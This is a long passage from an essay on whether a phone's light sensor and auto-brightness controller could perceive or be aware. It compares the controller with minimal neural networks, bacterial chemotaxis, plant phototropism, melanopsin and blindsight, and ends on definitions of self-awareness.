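Light wins after two steps and stays on. The winner could then feed three more units that set the screen, the ringer and the vibration motor. If light wins, the screen brightens, the ringer gets quieter and the motor switches off. Including the three sensors, the system has only nine units, yet it has limited capacity, competition and a broadcast that changes what the receivers do. Few supporters of global workspace theory would want to call it conscious.

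The obvious response is to require something more complex. Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had proposed in 1998 that consciousness needs a group of neurons with strong connections to one another, weaker connections to everything else, and a large repertoire of states. Herzog and colleagues met this condition with three groups of three neurons. Each neuron can be in any of 2ᵖ states, which we can write as a string of p ones and zeros. The neurons in a group agree on a string by majority vote, one digit at a time. If they start with 110, 100 and 011, they settle on 110. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds and each later vote takes half as long as the one before, so the total is

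100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ) milliseconds.

With p = 20, each neuron has more than a million possible states, and the group still agrees in less than a fifth of a second. In theory, then, a rich repertoire of states doesn't require many neurons.

Adding attention, cognition or size didn't make a system a much better candidate for awareness either. Attention needs only one extra input from another small group of cells. Cognition doesn't seem to be enough, because a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people. A chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, seems no more likely to be aware than a chain of three.

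The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who thinks that feedback between brain areas produces consciousness, accepted that even tiny networks have a very slight amount of it. This is consistent with his theory, but it again implies that a thermostat is conscious. It also raises the question of what happens when someone connects two conscious networks.

Another reply is that these theories were meant to apply only to brains. A workspace could explain why a person sees one thing and misses another, even if some objects with a workspace are not conscious. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, notes that many theories have this narrower aim. The reply is reasonable, but a theorist who gives it can no longer use the theory to show that a phone with a workspace would be conscious.

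A supporter could also say that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a workspace produces experience only when it connects enough sophisticated specialists. Herzog and colleagues would ask how much is enough, and why. They thought that feedback, attention and complexity were probably necessary, but that something else was needed too. *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) later included the argument in a checklist for judging theories.

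The argument relies on our confidence that small networks have no experience. Chalmers does not share that confidence, and nobody has tested whether it is justified. Other researchers build this assumption into their methods. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, developed a statistical model for estimating whether a system is conscious. They checked that it gave sensible answers for a human and a thermostat, which assumes that we already know whether a thermostat is conscious.

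### Which part would be the subject

If a phone met some theory's conditions for awareness, the subject of the experience might be the phone, the controller or something larger than either. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, call the problem of deciding which it is the boundary problem. A measure that gives the whole phone a positive score will probably also give one to some of its parts. It may do the same for the phone together with its plastic case, which contributes nothing, and for two phones side by side.

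The controller's boundary is especially unclear because the controller shares a processor with other programs and gets most of its feedback from the user. Under global workspace theory, the subject would presumably include whatever receives the broadcast. But a phone can send its light reading over the internet to a lamp in another room, and it would be odd if the phone's mind then extended to the lamp.

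Fekete and colleagues consider scoring every possible combination of a system's parts for consciousness and looking for the highest score. Even six parts give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations. They find this method makeshift because no one can check from outside whether the top-scoring combination is the one with the mind. They argue that experience doesn't depend on how an observer divides things up, so the boundary should come from an intrinsic property that the whole system has and its parts lack. Integrated information theory offers one such answer by counting only the set with the highest Φ as conscious.

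The alternative is to accept many subjects. If every pair of connected neurons had its own experience, a fully connected network of six neurons would contain 15 subjects. *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* proposes that even individual neurons are conscious, and that what looks like one mind is "a chorus of minds". The theory has to explain why most people feel that they are one subject, without relying on a single subject that has the feeling.

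Chalmers has raised the same problem for chatbots. Chandaria and colleagues report that he distinguishes the model, the hardware running it, a single conversation, and a virtual individual that can persist across conversations. A phone is easier to count than a chatbot because people can hold it, but that doesn't show that the phone is one subject.

### The case for a living body

There is a stronger case that an organism has a boundary of its own, because the organism makes that boundary. A cell builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that the cell uses to build more membrane. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Seth points out that a factory makes cars and a computer produces outputs, but neither produces itself, and the same is true of a phone.

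Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He uses "awareness" and "consciousness" as synonyms, so his view implies that no current phone is aware of anything. His argument starts from the idea that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they are wrong. He thinks a conscious perception is the brain's best current guess.

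The brain also makes guesses about the body, and these serve mainly to keep the body within safe limits. Body temperature is a simple example. If the brain expects 37°C with a typical variation of σ, and we assume a normal distribution, the error it has to reduce is

error = (T − 37)² / 2σ².

With σ = 0.5, the error is 2 at 38°C and 8 at 39°C. The body can reduce the error by sweating, and the person feels hot. Seth thinks this explains why emotions and moods feel good or bad while sights mostly don't. We use vision to work out what is there, while emotions help regulate the body.

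The formula alone would fit a thermostat equally well. For Seth, the important difference is that a brain's regulation extends down to individual cells. Each neuron has to keep itself alive, and some of the electrical spikes that neurons use to signal may also protect them from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Neurons also use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along fixed connections. So he doubts that anyone could separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Engineers, by contrast, separate a phone's brightness program from the chip so that the same program can run on many phones.

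In one thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts. If a neuron's signalling depends on its chemistry, it may be impossible to build a silicon part that matches the neuron in every situation. Seth adds, following Block, that the person's experience could change during the replacement without the person noticing.

Living things also have what Seth calls "skin in the game". An animal that misjudges the cold may die, but when a phone misjudges the light, its screen is only hard for its owner to read. Phones do protect themselves a little, by slowing down when they overheat and shutting down before the battery is empty. But they don't rebuild their own parts, and a phone can spend a year in a drawer and then work as before. This last difference isn't absolute, since some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years and then revive.

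Block suggests a different biological condition. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a state's role, which is what it does in a system, from its realiser, which is the mechanism that does it. For example, gears and transistors are different mechanisms that can both add numbers. Block thinks experience may depend on the mechanism as well as the role. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), his main candidate is the combination of electrical and chemical signalling in nervous systems. He told Carroll that the particular material might not matter, so neurons using different ions could perhaps do the same job.

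Under this "meat condition", a worm with a few hundred neurons could have experience while a phone that can hold a conversation has none. Block says he has no strong evidence for the condition and claims only that it is as plausible as the view that computation is enough. The critic who summarised his paper, like the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, asks what the chemical signals contribute. If they matter only because they change which neurons fire, another device that changed the firing in the same way should work equally well. If they matter in some other way, someone has to explain how.

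Some philosophers who are sympathetic to biology doubt Seth's version of biological naturalism. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the general view but thinks Seth probably relies too heavily on prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Other critics of Seth's position, which he set out for a wider audience in a 2026 essay, *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, don't see life and computation as opposites. *Only what is alive can be conscious* contrasts his position with the view of two Google researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, that life itself is "inherently computational".

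In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates two versions of the biological view and finds neither entirely convincing. In the first, computers can't achieve some general ability that consciousness requires. In the second, they could match an animal's abilities and still lack experience because of how they work at a finer level. A light sensor has neither the abilities nor the biology, so it can't help decide between the two versions.

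### A bacterium and a controller

Bacteria are a better test of what life adds, because the behaviour of some is barely more complicated than that of the auto-brightness controller. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, swims towards certain nutrients, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It steers by comparing the nutrient concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago.

When receptor proteins on a bacterium's surface bind to a nutrient such as the amino acid aspartate, they weaken a chemical signal inside the cell that makes its motors reverse. While the signal is weak, the motors turn steadily and the bacterium swims in a fairly straight line. When the signal strengthens, some motors reverse and the bacterium tumbles, which points it in a new, random direction. It therefore swims for longer between tumbles when nutrient levels are rising than when they aren't.

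The memory is also chemical. Enzymes add small tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors and remove them again, which gradually cancels the effect of a steady concentration. The number of tags records what the concentration was a few seconds earlier. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg found that the bacterium in effect compares the last second with the three seconds before it. In simplified form,

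change = average over the last second − average over the previous three seconds.

If the concentration rises steadily from 10 to 14 units in four seconds, the averages are 13.5 and 11.5, and the difference of +2 means the bacterium keeps swimming. If it falls from 14 to 10, the difference is −2 and the bacterium soon tumbles.

| | *E. coli* | Auto-brightness controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Receptors bind to a nutrient | Light frees charge in the photodiode |
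| Memory | Methyl groups on the receptors | Stored readings and the accepted light level |
| Comparison | The last second with the three before it | Two averages with two thresholds |
| Action | Swims on or tumbles | Brightens, dims or does nothing |
| Effect on later readings | Large, because the bacterium has moved | Very small |
| Effect on the system itself | Food to repair and copy itself | A change in how fast the battery drains |

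The first four rows describe similar devices, though the controller has, if anything, a longer memory and more finely graded action. A supporter of the biological view sees the difference in the last two rows. The philosopher Evan Thompson argued in *Mind in Life* (2007) that sugar is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it, and that chemistry alone doesn't make it good or bad. A bacterium gives some things in its surroundings a value for it just by staying alive, and Thompson calls its activity sense-making.

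However, sensing can be only loosely connected to staying alive. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, and that mutants that couldn't digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it. The steering mechanism responds to a chemical whether or not it benefits the cell. Natural selection kept the mechanism because it usually leads to food, much as engineers kept the light sensor because it usually makes the screen readable. Other bacteria steer by changes in their own energy supply, and Seth cites research suggesting that even chemotaxis (steering by chemicals) may be inseparable from metabolism. The case for a real difference from the light sensor is stronger for the bacteria that track their own energy.

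Some bacteria also sense light. In 2016 Nils Schuergers and colleagues found that the round cells of *Synechocystis*, a photosynthetic bacterium, act as tiny lenses. Each cell focuses light from one side onto its opposite edge, then moves away from the bright spot, towards the light. The cell can detect which direction the light comes from, which a phone's ambient light sensor cannot do, and it uses the light for energy.

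Thompson doubted in 2007 that a single cell has consciousness, but in a 2022 paper, *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, he treated the possibility as open. The biochemist Nick Lane has suggested a physical basis for it. As Seth describes the proposal, the voltage across a bacterium's membrane reflects the state of the whole cell in its surroundings, because metabolism both maintains that voltage and depends on it. Lane thinks this could be a very simple kind of feeling. The psychologist Arthur Reber goes further and argues that every living cell is conscious. But a phone's battery level also sums up the state of the phone, so to show that a cell feels anything, Lane would need to explain why its membrane voltage comes with a feeling.

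### Light without eyes

Plants sense light in far more elaborate ways than a phone's sensor does, but they have no nervous system. When blue light falls on one side of a young shoot, proteins called phototropins respond most strongly on that side. The shoot then sends more of the growth hormone auxin to its shaded side, where the cells lengthen, so it bends towards the light. In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis reported that covering the tips of grass seedlings stopped them bending. The bending happens lower down, so the tip was sensing the light and the part below was responding.

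A plant can also distinguish a neighbour's shade from a cloud's. Leaves absorb most red light but let through or reflect much of the far-red light, which has a slightly longer wavelength. Suppose direct sunlight contains 120 units of red and 100 of far-red, a ratio of 1.2. A cloud that halves both amounts does not change the ratio. Under other leaves there might be 12 units of red and 80 of far-red, a ratio of 0.15. Many plants respond to a low ratio by growing taller. An ambient light sensor that reports only lux could not distinguish the two kinds of shade.

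A few researchers think that plants are conscious. They point out that plants send electrical signals, that anaesthetics stop a Venus flytrap from closing, and that some plants appear to learn. In 2014 the ecologist Monica Gagliano and colleagues dropped potted *Mimosa* plants repeatedly. The plants folded their leaves at first, then stopped, and still ignored the drop about a month later. In 2016 she reported that pea seedlings learned to grow towards a fan that had blown from the same side as a light. That would have been more impressive, because the plants would have learned to associate two different things. But Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants and found no evidence of such learning.

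The plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and seven colleagues replied to these claims in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019). They argued that plants use electrical signals for jobs such as controlling water and coordinating growth, but have nothing like the networks in an animal's brain. They relied on Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who had concluded from the anatomy and behaviour of many animals that consciousness needs a fairly complex brain, and that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses have one.

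Plants are very good at detecting and using light, but the evidence so far gives us little reason to think that they experience it. Someone who thinks that plants have a different kind of consciousness could fairly object that criteria drawn from animals were bound to exclude them, but this objection isn't evidence that plants are conscious. Learning to ignore a harmless drop doesn't require experience, since a short program could do the same. Anaesthetics affect membranes and proteins in many kinds of cell, so a flytrap that stops closing under anaesthetic hasn't been shown to have lost any feeling.

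### Needs and experience

A tree can die without water, so it has something at stake that a phone doesn't. That doesn't show that the tree feels thirsty. Being alive explains why things can be good or bad for an organism, but a theory of experience also has to explain why some of those things feel good or bad.

Seth accepts that his argument doesn't show that all life is conscious. He suggests that consciousness may require an organism to combine many signals from its body and surroundings in order to survive, but leaves open exactly what separates conscious organisms from the others. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar concession in an earlier paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*. He begins with metabolism, then turns to animals and their nervous systems because thinking about life in general "only goes so far".

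If a bacterium and a tree are alive but feel nothing, then something else about a dog must explain much of why it feels. A critic can ask why that additional feature wouldn't be enough in a robot. Saad argues in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that many supposedly close links between biology and consciousness don't answer this question. For example, even if experience evolved because it helped animals survive, an engineer might still be able to build it into something that isn't alive. The biological view rules that out only if consciousness strictly requires life. Seth's best reason for thinking it does is that, in a brain, combining signals and staying alive seem to be one process.

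He also expects the mystery to shrink with progress. Biologists once thought life needed a vital force, and they lost interest in the idea as they explained growth, heredity and metabolism. He hopes that explaining the particular qualities of experiences, such as the pleasantness of warmth, will have the same effect. Chalmers has long objected to this comparison. The vital force was supposed to explain what living things do, which chemistry turned out to explain, but explaining everything a person does still seems to leave the puzzle about experience.

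General anaesthesia shows that being alive isn't enough for experience, even in people. The patient's cells keep repairing themselves and burning fuel, but experience usually stops, so some more specific change in the brain must be responsible. Many researchers think that anaesthetics disrupt communication between brain areas, which would fit workspace theory and other theories that don't rely on metabolism. Lane proposes instead that anaesthetics interfere with mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. To support the biological view, an experiment would have to show that disrupting mitochondria removes experience even when neurons still communicate normally. This will be hard to do because neurons need that energy to communicate.

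## Whether perception can occur without experience

Even if Seth is right that no phone feels anything, a phone might still perceive light, as long as perception can occur without experience. If perception requires experience, calling the light sensor a perceiver assumes that it has experience, which is the point in dispute. Much of the evidence on this question comes from people who respond to light that they say they can't see.

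### The body's own light meter

In ordinary vision, light stimulates the rods and cones in the outer retina, and their signals reach the brain through ganglion cells. A few ganglion cells also respond to light directly, because they contain a pigment called melanopsin. They are most sensitive to blue light with a wavelength of about 480 nanometres, and they help set the body clock and adjust pupil size. Both jobs depend on the overall amount of light and don't need an image, like setting the brightness of a screen.

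This light meter is in the eye. A 1998 study reported that bright light on the skin behind the knee could shift the body clock, but according to *Circadian Photoentrainment in Mice and Humans*, every group that tried to repeat the result failed. The eye can set the body clock without working rods and cones. *Short-Wavelength Light Sensitivity of Circadian, Pupillary, and Visual Awareness* (Zaidi, Hull and colleagues, 2007) showed this with two blind people. One was a 56-year-old man who had lost all perception of light in his mid-30s. The other was an 87-year-old woman with an inherited disease, whose scans showed no outer retina. Both still slept and woke on a normal 24-hour cycle.

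The man spent 14 days in a laboratory, where he sat for six and a half hours at a time in blue (460 nanometres) or green light (555 nanometres, where daytime vision is most sensitive). Both lights delivered the same number of photons. The blue light cut his melatonin, a hormone the body releases at night, by 57 percent and delayed his body clock by 1.2 hours. It also increased a brain rhythm that the researchers treated as a sign of alertness. The green light had no effect on melatonin and delayed the clock by only 0.4 hours.

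The woman's pupils had not responded to a doctor's penlight. They did shrink when Zaidi and colleagues used lights that lasted 10 seconds, and they were most sensitive at about 480 nanometres. A brief flash is a poor test of melanopsin. *Chromatic Pupillometry Methods for Assessing Photoreceptor Health* attributes the pupil's response to short flashes mainly to rods and cones, and reports that the response to continuous bright light is strongest at about 480 to 500 nanometres.

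The researchers then asked the woman which of two time periods contained a light. She hesitated, because she didn't think she could see any. At 481 nanometres she did much better than chance, but at seven other wavelengths between 420 and 580 nanometres she did no better than chance. She said the 481-nanometre light gave her a sense of "brightness".

This result comes from one person, and the tests couldn't completely rule out a few surviving rods or cones. Melanopsin also absorbs light at 460 and 500 nanometres, so her failure at those wavelengths suggests that the light she did detect was only just strong enough. Zaidi and colleagues suggested that melanopsin could affect what she saw because, in primates, the cells that contain it also send signals to the part of the brain that relays them to the visual cortex.

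Later experiments with sighted people support the idea that melanopsin contributes to experience. In 2012 Timothy Brown and colleagues found evidence that it affects how bright a light looks, beyond what the cones contribute. In 2017 Manuel Spitschan and colleagues designed three-second pulses of light that stimulated melanopsin while keeping the cones' response nearly constant. The pulses produced activity in the visual cortex of all four people scanned. Twenty other people described the pulses as an unpleasant, blurry brightness that quickly faded.

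So the same kind of cell can adjust the body clock without any apparent experience and also contribute to a sense of brightness. The difference probably lies in what the brain does with the signal, so examining the light detector alone wouldn't reveal it. But the body clock isn't a good example of perception without experience, because many people would deny that it perceives anything. Burge would class it as sensory registration, since it has a biological function but shows no sign of representing things beyond the body.

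### Blindsight

Blindsight is a better candidate, because people with it use visual information to make deliberate choices. It can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey recalls working with Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex Lawrence Weiskrantz had removed. She seemed completely blind. Humphrey reasoned that she still had the older pathway that frogs see with, so he sat with her and rewarded any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor.

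Helen couldn't say whether she experienced any of this, but human patients can. The best-known patient, GY, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain after a traffic accident at age eight. He said he had lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Researchers test such patients by showing them something in the blind area and asking them to choose between two answers, such as whether a line was horizontal or vertical, even if they think they saw nothing.

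How well people with blindsight do depends on the task. The philosopher Ian Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that their accuracy for the direction of a moving stimulus can approach 100 percent, and that one patient, DB, could tell X's from O's. But when another patient, GY, had to say which of two places contained a striped patch, he was right only 64 percent of the time even at high contrast, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, 2025) reports that such patients are often surprised to learn that they beat chance, because they felt they were guessing.

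Most researchers take this to show that people can discriminate things they have no experience of. Phillips thinks the patients do have experiences, though very poor and unusual ones, and that they say "no" because they are cautious.

### How caution can look like blindness

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can detect a stimulus from how much evidence they require before reporting it. It assumes that each trial produces an internal response of some strength. Because the nervous system is noisy, some response occurs even when there is no stimulus.

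Suppose that the response averages 0 without a stimulus and 2 with one, and that in both cases it varies from trial to trial in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The person's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations:

d′ = (2 − 0) / 1 = 2.

The person says "yes" when the response is above a level called the criterion. A neutral criterion lies halfway between the averages, at 1. The bias, c, is the criterion's distance from that halfway point, so a very cautious person with a criterion of 3 has a c of 2.

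In a different task, the stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the person says which. They can pick the interval with the stronger response, so they don't need a criterion. The difference between the two responses averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so the stimulus produces the stronger response 92 percent of the time.

| Criterion | "Yes" with a stimulus | "Yes" without one | Correct choice of interval |
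|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (1) | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| Cautious (3) | 16% | 0.1% | 92% |

The cautious person denies seeing 84 percent of stimuli but chooses the right interval 92 percent of the time. With half the sensitivity (d′ = 1) and the same bias, they would deny seeing 93 percent of stimuli but still choose correctly 76 percent of the time.

The auto-brightness controller also has a criterion, which is its threshold for brightening the screen. A rise from 300 to 320 lux has no visible effect on the screen, but anyone with access to the sensor's readings could tell that the light had increased.

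Phillips's main evidence comes from GY. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's bias was about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was there, and close to 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. For moving stimuli, this difference in bias seemed to fully explain why he performed differently on the two tasks, since his sensitivity in them matched as it would in someone with ordinary vision.

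For stationary stimuli, however, GY was more sensitive when choosing between intervals, even after the usual mathematical correction for the difference between the tasks. Phillips replies that his criterion may have been unstable. If the criterion in the example varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, the measured sensitivity in the yes-or-no task would fall to

2 / √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4,

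while the choice between intervals would stay 92 percent correct. Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed this explanation themselves, and found patterns in the order of GY's answers that fit it.

In another experiment, researchers asked GY to choose the place where the striped patch did not appear. At high contrast, he wrongly chose the patch's location 62 percent of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to find it. They argued that he would have avoided the patch if he had been conscious of it. Phillips suggests that GY may have followed the rule "choose as usual unless I see the patch, and then choose the other place". If he was very cautious about what counted as seeing, he would hardly ever have switched. Phillips also finds it odd that unconscious information could guide a slow, deliberate choice of one place but not of the other.

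Signal detection theory can't settle whether GY has experiences in his blind area, because it doesn't specify whether the internal response is conscious. It shows only that his denials are weak evidence that he has none. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that Phillips's explanation works for some studies, but reply that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patients' visual sensitivity would predict. If so, blindsight would still show that awareness can be impaired more than performance, even if some awareness remains.

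### Asking patients in other ways

Patients sometimes report more when researchers ask different questions. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual blindsight results with a patient called GR. They then let her report her experience in finer degrees, and concluded that her vision was conscious but severely degraded. *On the bright side of blindsight* (Beatrice de Gelder, Humphrey and Alan Pegna, 2024) describes a patient with damage to the primary visual cortex on both sides of the brain, who could detect coloured objects, especially red ones, though slowly, and reported being fully aware of the colour.

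Kronemer and colleagues tested eight people who had lost part of their vision through brain damage. They recorded changes in pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements, and asked the patients after each set of trials whether they had seen or sensed any images. All eight reported seeing or sensing something in the blind area at least occasionally, and four did so often.

One patient at first denied any awareness in his blind area, but his eyes clearly responded to images there. When the researchers asked him to report any sensation at all, whether or not he thought it was related to the images, he described a "feeling of movement", or a vibration, that consistently occurred when an image appeared. He had never realised that the two were connected. Another patient often saw images in his blind area but couldn't tell the red ones from the grey ones. He had to press a key only for red, so he never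 pressed it, and his results looked like those of someone who saw nothing.

Both cases support Phillips, but a third may not. In that case, a woman's blinks and eye movements responded to images that she rarely reported seeing. Her brain may have been processing them unconsciously, though the researchers couldn't rule out some awareness. They warn that eye responses can occur with or without experience, so measuring them can show when a patient's report needs checking but can't replace the report.

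Measuring reaction times is another way to avoid the patient's criterion. If a stimulus in the blind area speeds up responses to one that the patient can see, the brain must be processing both. But *Blindsight and residual vision* (2026) concludes that current versions of this test are unreliable and miss some patients who show blindsight in other tasks. Even a better version would show only that the brain had processed the stimulus in the blind area, since an unconscious signal could also speed up a response.

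Results from people with ordinary vision are also mixed. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *New methods, old questions*, describe a 2015 experiment by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau in which people made two visual judgements and said which one they trusted more. Whenever people judged better than chance, they also had some awareness of what they were judging. But in a 2024 study, people did better than chance at identifying shapes they had rated as invisible. Shapes rated invisible affected only people's fastest responses, while visible shapes affected slow ones too. The researchers saw this difference as a sign of unconscious processing, but a weak conscious signal might have had the same effect.

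### Hidden pictures and hidden colours

In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Phillips and Block discuss evidence that doesn't depend on brain damage. Block prefers a method called continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a still picture while the other sees colourful patterns that change about ten times a second. People typically see only the patterns, often for many seconds. They do no better than chance when guessing what the hidden picture was, and they are no more confident when they guess right than when they guess wrong.

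In a 2006 experiment he cites, the hidden picture showed a nude on one side and a scrambled version on the other. People then briefly saw a striped patch on one side and judged which way it tilted. Since attention improves such judgements, the researchers could work out which side had attracted attention. The nudes attracted or repelled people's attention roughly in line with their sexual preferences. The researchers excluded anyone who noticed a difference between the two sides.

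Block argues that this was perception by the person, because it depended on the person's own preferences. Phillips answers that pupil size also varies with sexual preference, even though people don't choose it. The visual system might likewise direct attention as a reflex, without the person perceiving anything. Block knows of no evidence that attention to this kind of feature works like a reflex, and points out that even the pupil's response to light depends partly on attention and imagination.

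Excluding people who noticed something can also give misleading results. Jimenez and colleagues explain that when researchers keep only those who score low on a test of awareness, some will have scored low by chance and be more aware than their scores suggest.

Block also cited studies in which odd pictures, such as a basketball game with a watermelon for a ball, broke through the flashing patterns sooner than normal pictures did. Phillips objected that odd pictures might just be easier to notice once they begin to appear. Block accepted that the control experiments in this kind of study had been inadequate, though he thought the watermelon study was probably less affected.

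The evidence that matters most for Burge's account comes from a 2014 experiment on colour. People named the colour of a shape after a brief coloured flash that they could not detect. The lighting changed between the flash and the shape, so the two could match either in surface colour or in the wavelengths that reached the eye, but not in both. People answered about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched. Their visual systems had apparently corrected for the light, as a camera's white balance does, even though they were unaware of the flash.

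Phillips accepts that this is arguably good evidence of unconscious constancy. But he thinks the flash affected only how quickly the visual system handled the next colour, and that people couldn't use it to decide anything. He denies that this is perception by the person, which Burge's account requires.

Blindsight has the opposite weakness. Patients can use the information in deliberate choices, but blindsight may not involve constancy. Burge writes that it does, for movement, location and size. But Weiskrantz, who did much of the early research, wrote in 2002 that he knew of no blindsight study that had tested size constancy or any other kind. Later results were evidence against constancy. DB matched colours by wavelength alone, like a camera without white balance, and GY seemed to detect movement only as changes in light, without seeing anything move.

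| Case | Constancy | Guides the person's own choices | Without experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light resets the body clock | No sign of it | No | Apparently |
| Blindsight | Doubtful | Yes, when someone asks them to choose | Disputed |
| Hidden nudes | Not shown | Disputed | Probably |
| Undetected coloured flash | Yes | No | Probably |

None of these cases clearly meets all three conditions. There is good evidence that the visual system processes information unconsciously, and in the colour experiment this processing goes beyond measuring the light that reaches the eye. But whether a person can perceive something without any experience of it remains open.

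### Whether experience is part of perception

Burge and Block regard conscious and unconscious seeing as two varieties of the same thing. On this view, a state is a perception because it represents something in the world, whether or not it feels like anything. If the same visual process can represent a surface as red with or without experience, experience can't be what makes it represent the surface. Block admits that there is no scientific proof that any state is unconscious, but adds that there is no such proof that a reader is conscious of the page either. He thinks good reasons are enough in both cases.

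The philosopher Naomi Eilan disagrees with Burge about ordinary, conscious perception. In *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*, she defends a relational view, on which seeing a red table is a direct relation to the table and its colour. The table is part of the experience, not just the outside cause of an inner state that could have occurred without the table.

Eilan imagines a sceptic who asks how someone looking at a table knows that it is red, rather than having some other property that fits the same pattern of similarities and differences. The same question applies to the auto-brightness controller's numbers, which could stand for humidity if other parts were attached. A person with ordinary sight can answer, "I mean that colour, the one I'm looking at." A blindsight patient who correctly guesses "red" can't, because no colour seems present to them. Eilan concludes that experience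 gives people a kind of contact with the world that unconscious representation doesn't.

Burge could answer the sceptic without mentioning experience. Human vision evolved to respond to the real colours and shapes of things, so its states are about those colours and shapes. Eilan accepts that this works as a formal answer, but thinks it leaves the sighted person no better placed than the blindsight patient, which seems wrong. Whether this objection is convincing depends largely on how strongly one feels that the sighted person has a better answer. Someone could share that feeling and still doubt that the table itself is part of the experience. The relational view also has to explain how the world of colours and shapes as people see them can be the world physics describes.

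Burge argues against the relational view by appealing to vision science, which classifies perceptions by how the visual system processes its input. By that standard, seeing a table and hallucinating one can be the same type of state, although only one involves a table. Eilan replies that vision science isn't meant to explain what conscious experience is, so we can't use it to decide how to classify experiences.

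Eilan allows that Burge's account may be right for blindsight, and doesn't claim that all perception is conscious. On a stricter view, a state without experience isn't perception at all, so the person in the colour experiment didn't perceive the flash, however much their visual system processed it.

### What this means for the phone

Blindsight is limited evidence about phones because a patient presumably experiences hearing the question, understanding it and deciding to guess. Even if Phillips is wrong about blindsight, the condition shows only that someone who has experience can perceive a particular thing without experiencing it, not that something with no experience at all can perceive. If Phillips is right, it doesn't follow that a phone's responses to light come with experience, because the link he defends is between awareness and deliberate choices in people.

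On Burge's and Block's view, a phone wouldn't need experience to perceive. The photodiode and the auto-brightness controller fail Burge's test because they lack constancy. A phone that corrects for the light and identifies a green shirt comes closer to passing. If such a phone also counted as an individual with behaviour of its own, it could perceive the shirt without feeling anything. Evidence that it perceived the shirt would then not be evidence for or against its having experience.

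On Eilan's view, a phone without experience could have at most the kind of contact with the shirt that a blindsight patient might have. Its states could depend on the shirt's colour and be right or wrong about it, but the colour wouldn't be present to the phone.

If all perception is conscious, nobody can say that a phone perceives light until they have shown that it has experience. They would also have to show that the experience is about light. According to integrated information theory, a photodiode with a feedback loop would have an experience, but not one about light.

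## What self-awareness means and how it is tested

People use "self-awareness" for abilities as different as feeling where one's hands are and dreading old age. Some phones subtract their own screen's light from the light sensor's reading, which counts as a little self-awareness in one sense of the word but not in most.

### Five abilities with one name

The simplest of these abilities is telling the effects of one's own actions from outside events. Babies seem to have it from birth. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) describes an experiment with day-old babies, who naturally turn their heads towards a touch on the cheek. They did so more when the experimenter's finger touched them than when their own hand did.

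Babies seem to have a model of their own bodies. Rochat and his colleagues found that babies were less inclined to reach for an object when they wore weights on their wrists. They could still move their arms easily, but the weights made it harder to lean forward without toppling over. The psychologist Ulric Neisser called the self that people perceive directly in relation to their physical surroundings the "ecological self". In *The Perceived Self* (1994), he treats perceiving this self, and the sense of self that comes from dealing with other people, as the foundation for more intellectual kinds of self-knowledge.

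Gordon Gallup, the psychologist who devised the best-known test of self-awareness, uses a stricter definition, under which an animal is self-aware if it can become the object of its own attention. He treats an animal's ability to recognise itself in a mirror as evidence that it can.

Other writers ask whether a system monitors its own states. In higher-order theories of consciousness, these must be mental states, while engineers may mean only states like temperature and battery charge.

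Finally, people think of themselves as continuing through time. Neisser called this the "extended self", which depends on memory and anticipation. It develops late. Rochat reports that three-year-olds reach for a sticker on their heads when they see it in live video, but not when they watch a replay three minutes later. One three-year-old watching herself on a screen gave her name, pointed out the sticker, and asked why the girl was wearing her shirt.

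| Ability | Example in people | Closest thing on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Telling one's own effects from outside events | A newborn responds less to its own touch | Subtracting the screen's light from the sensor's reading |
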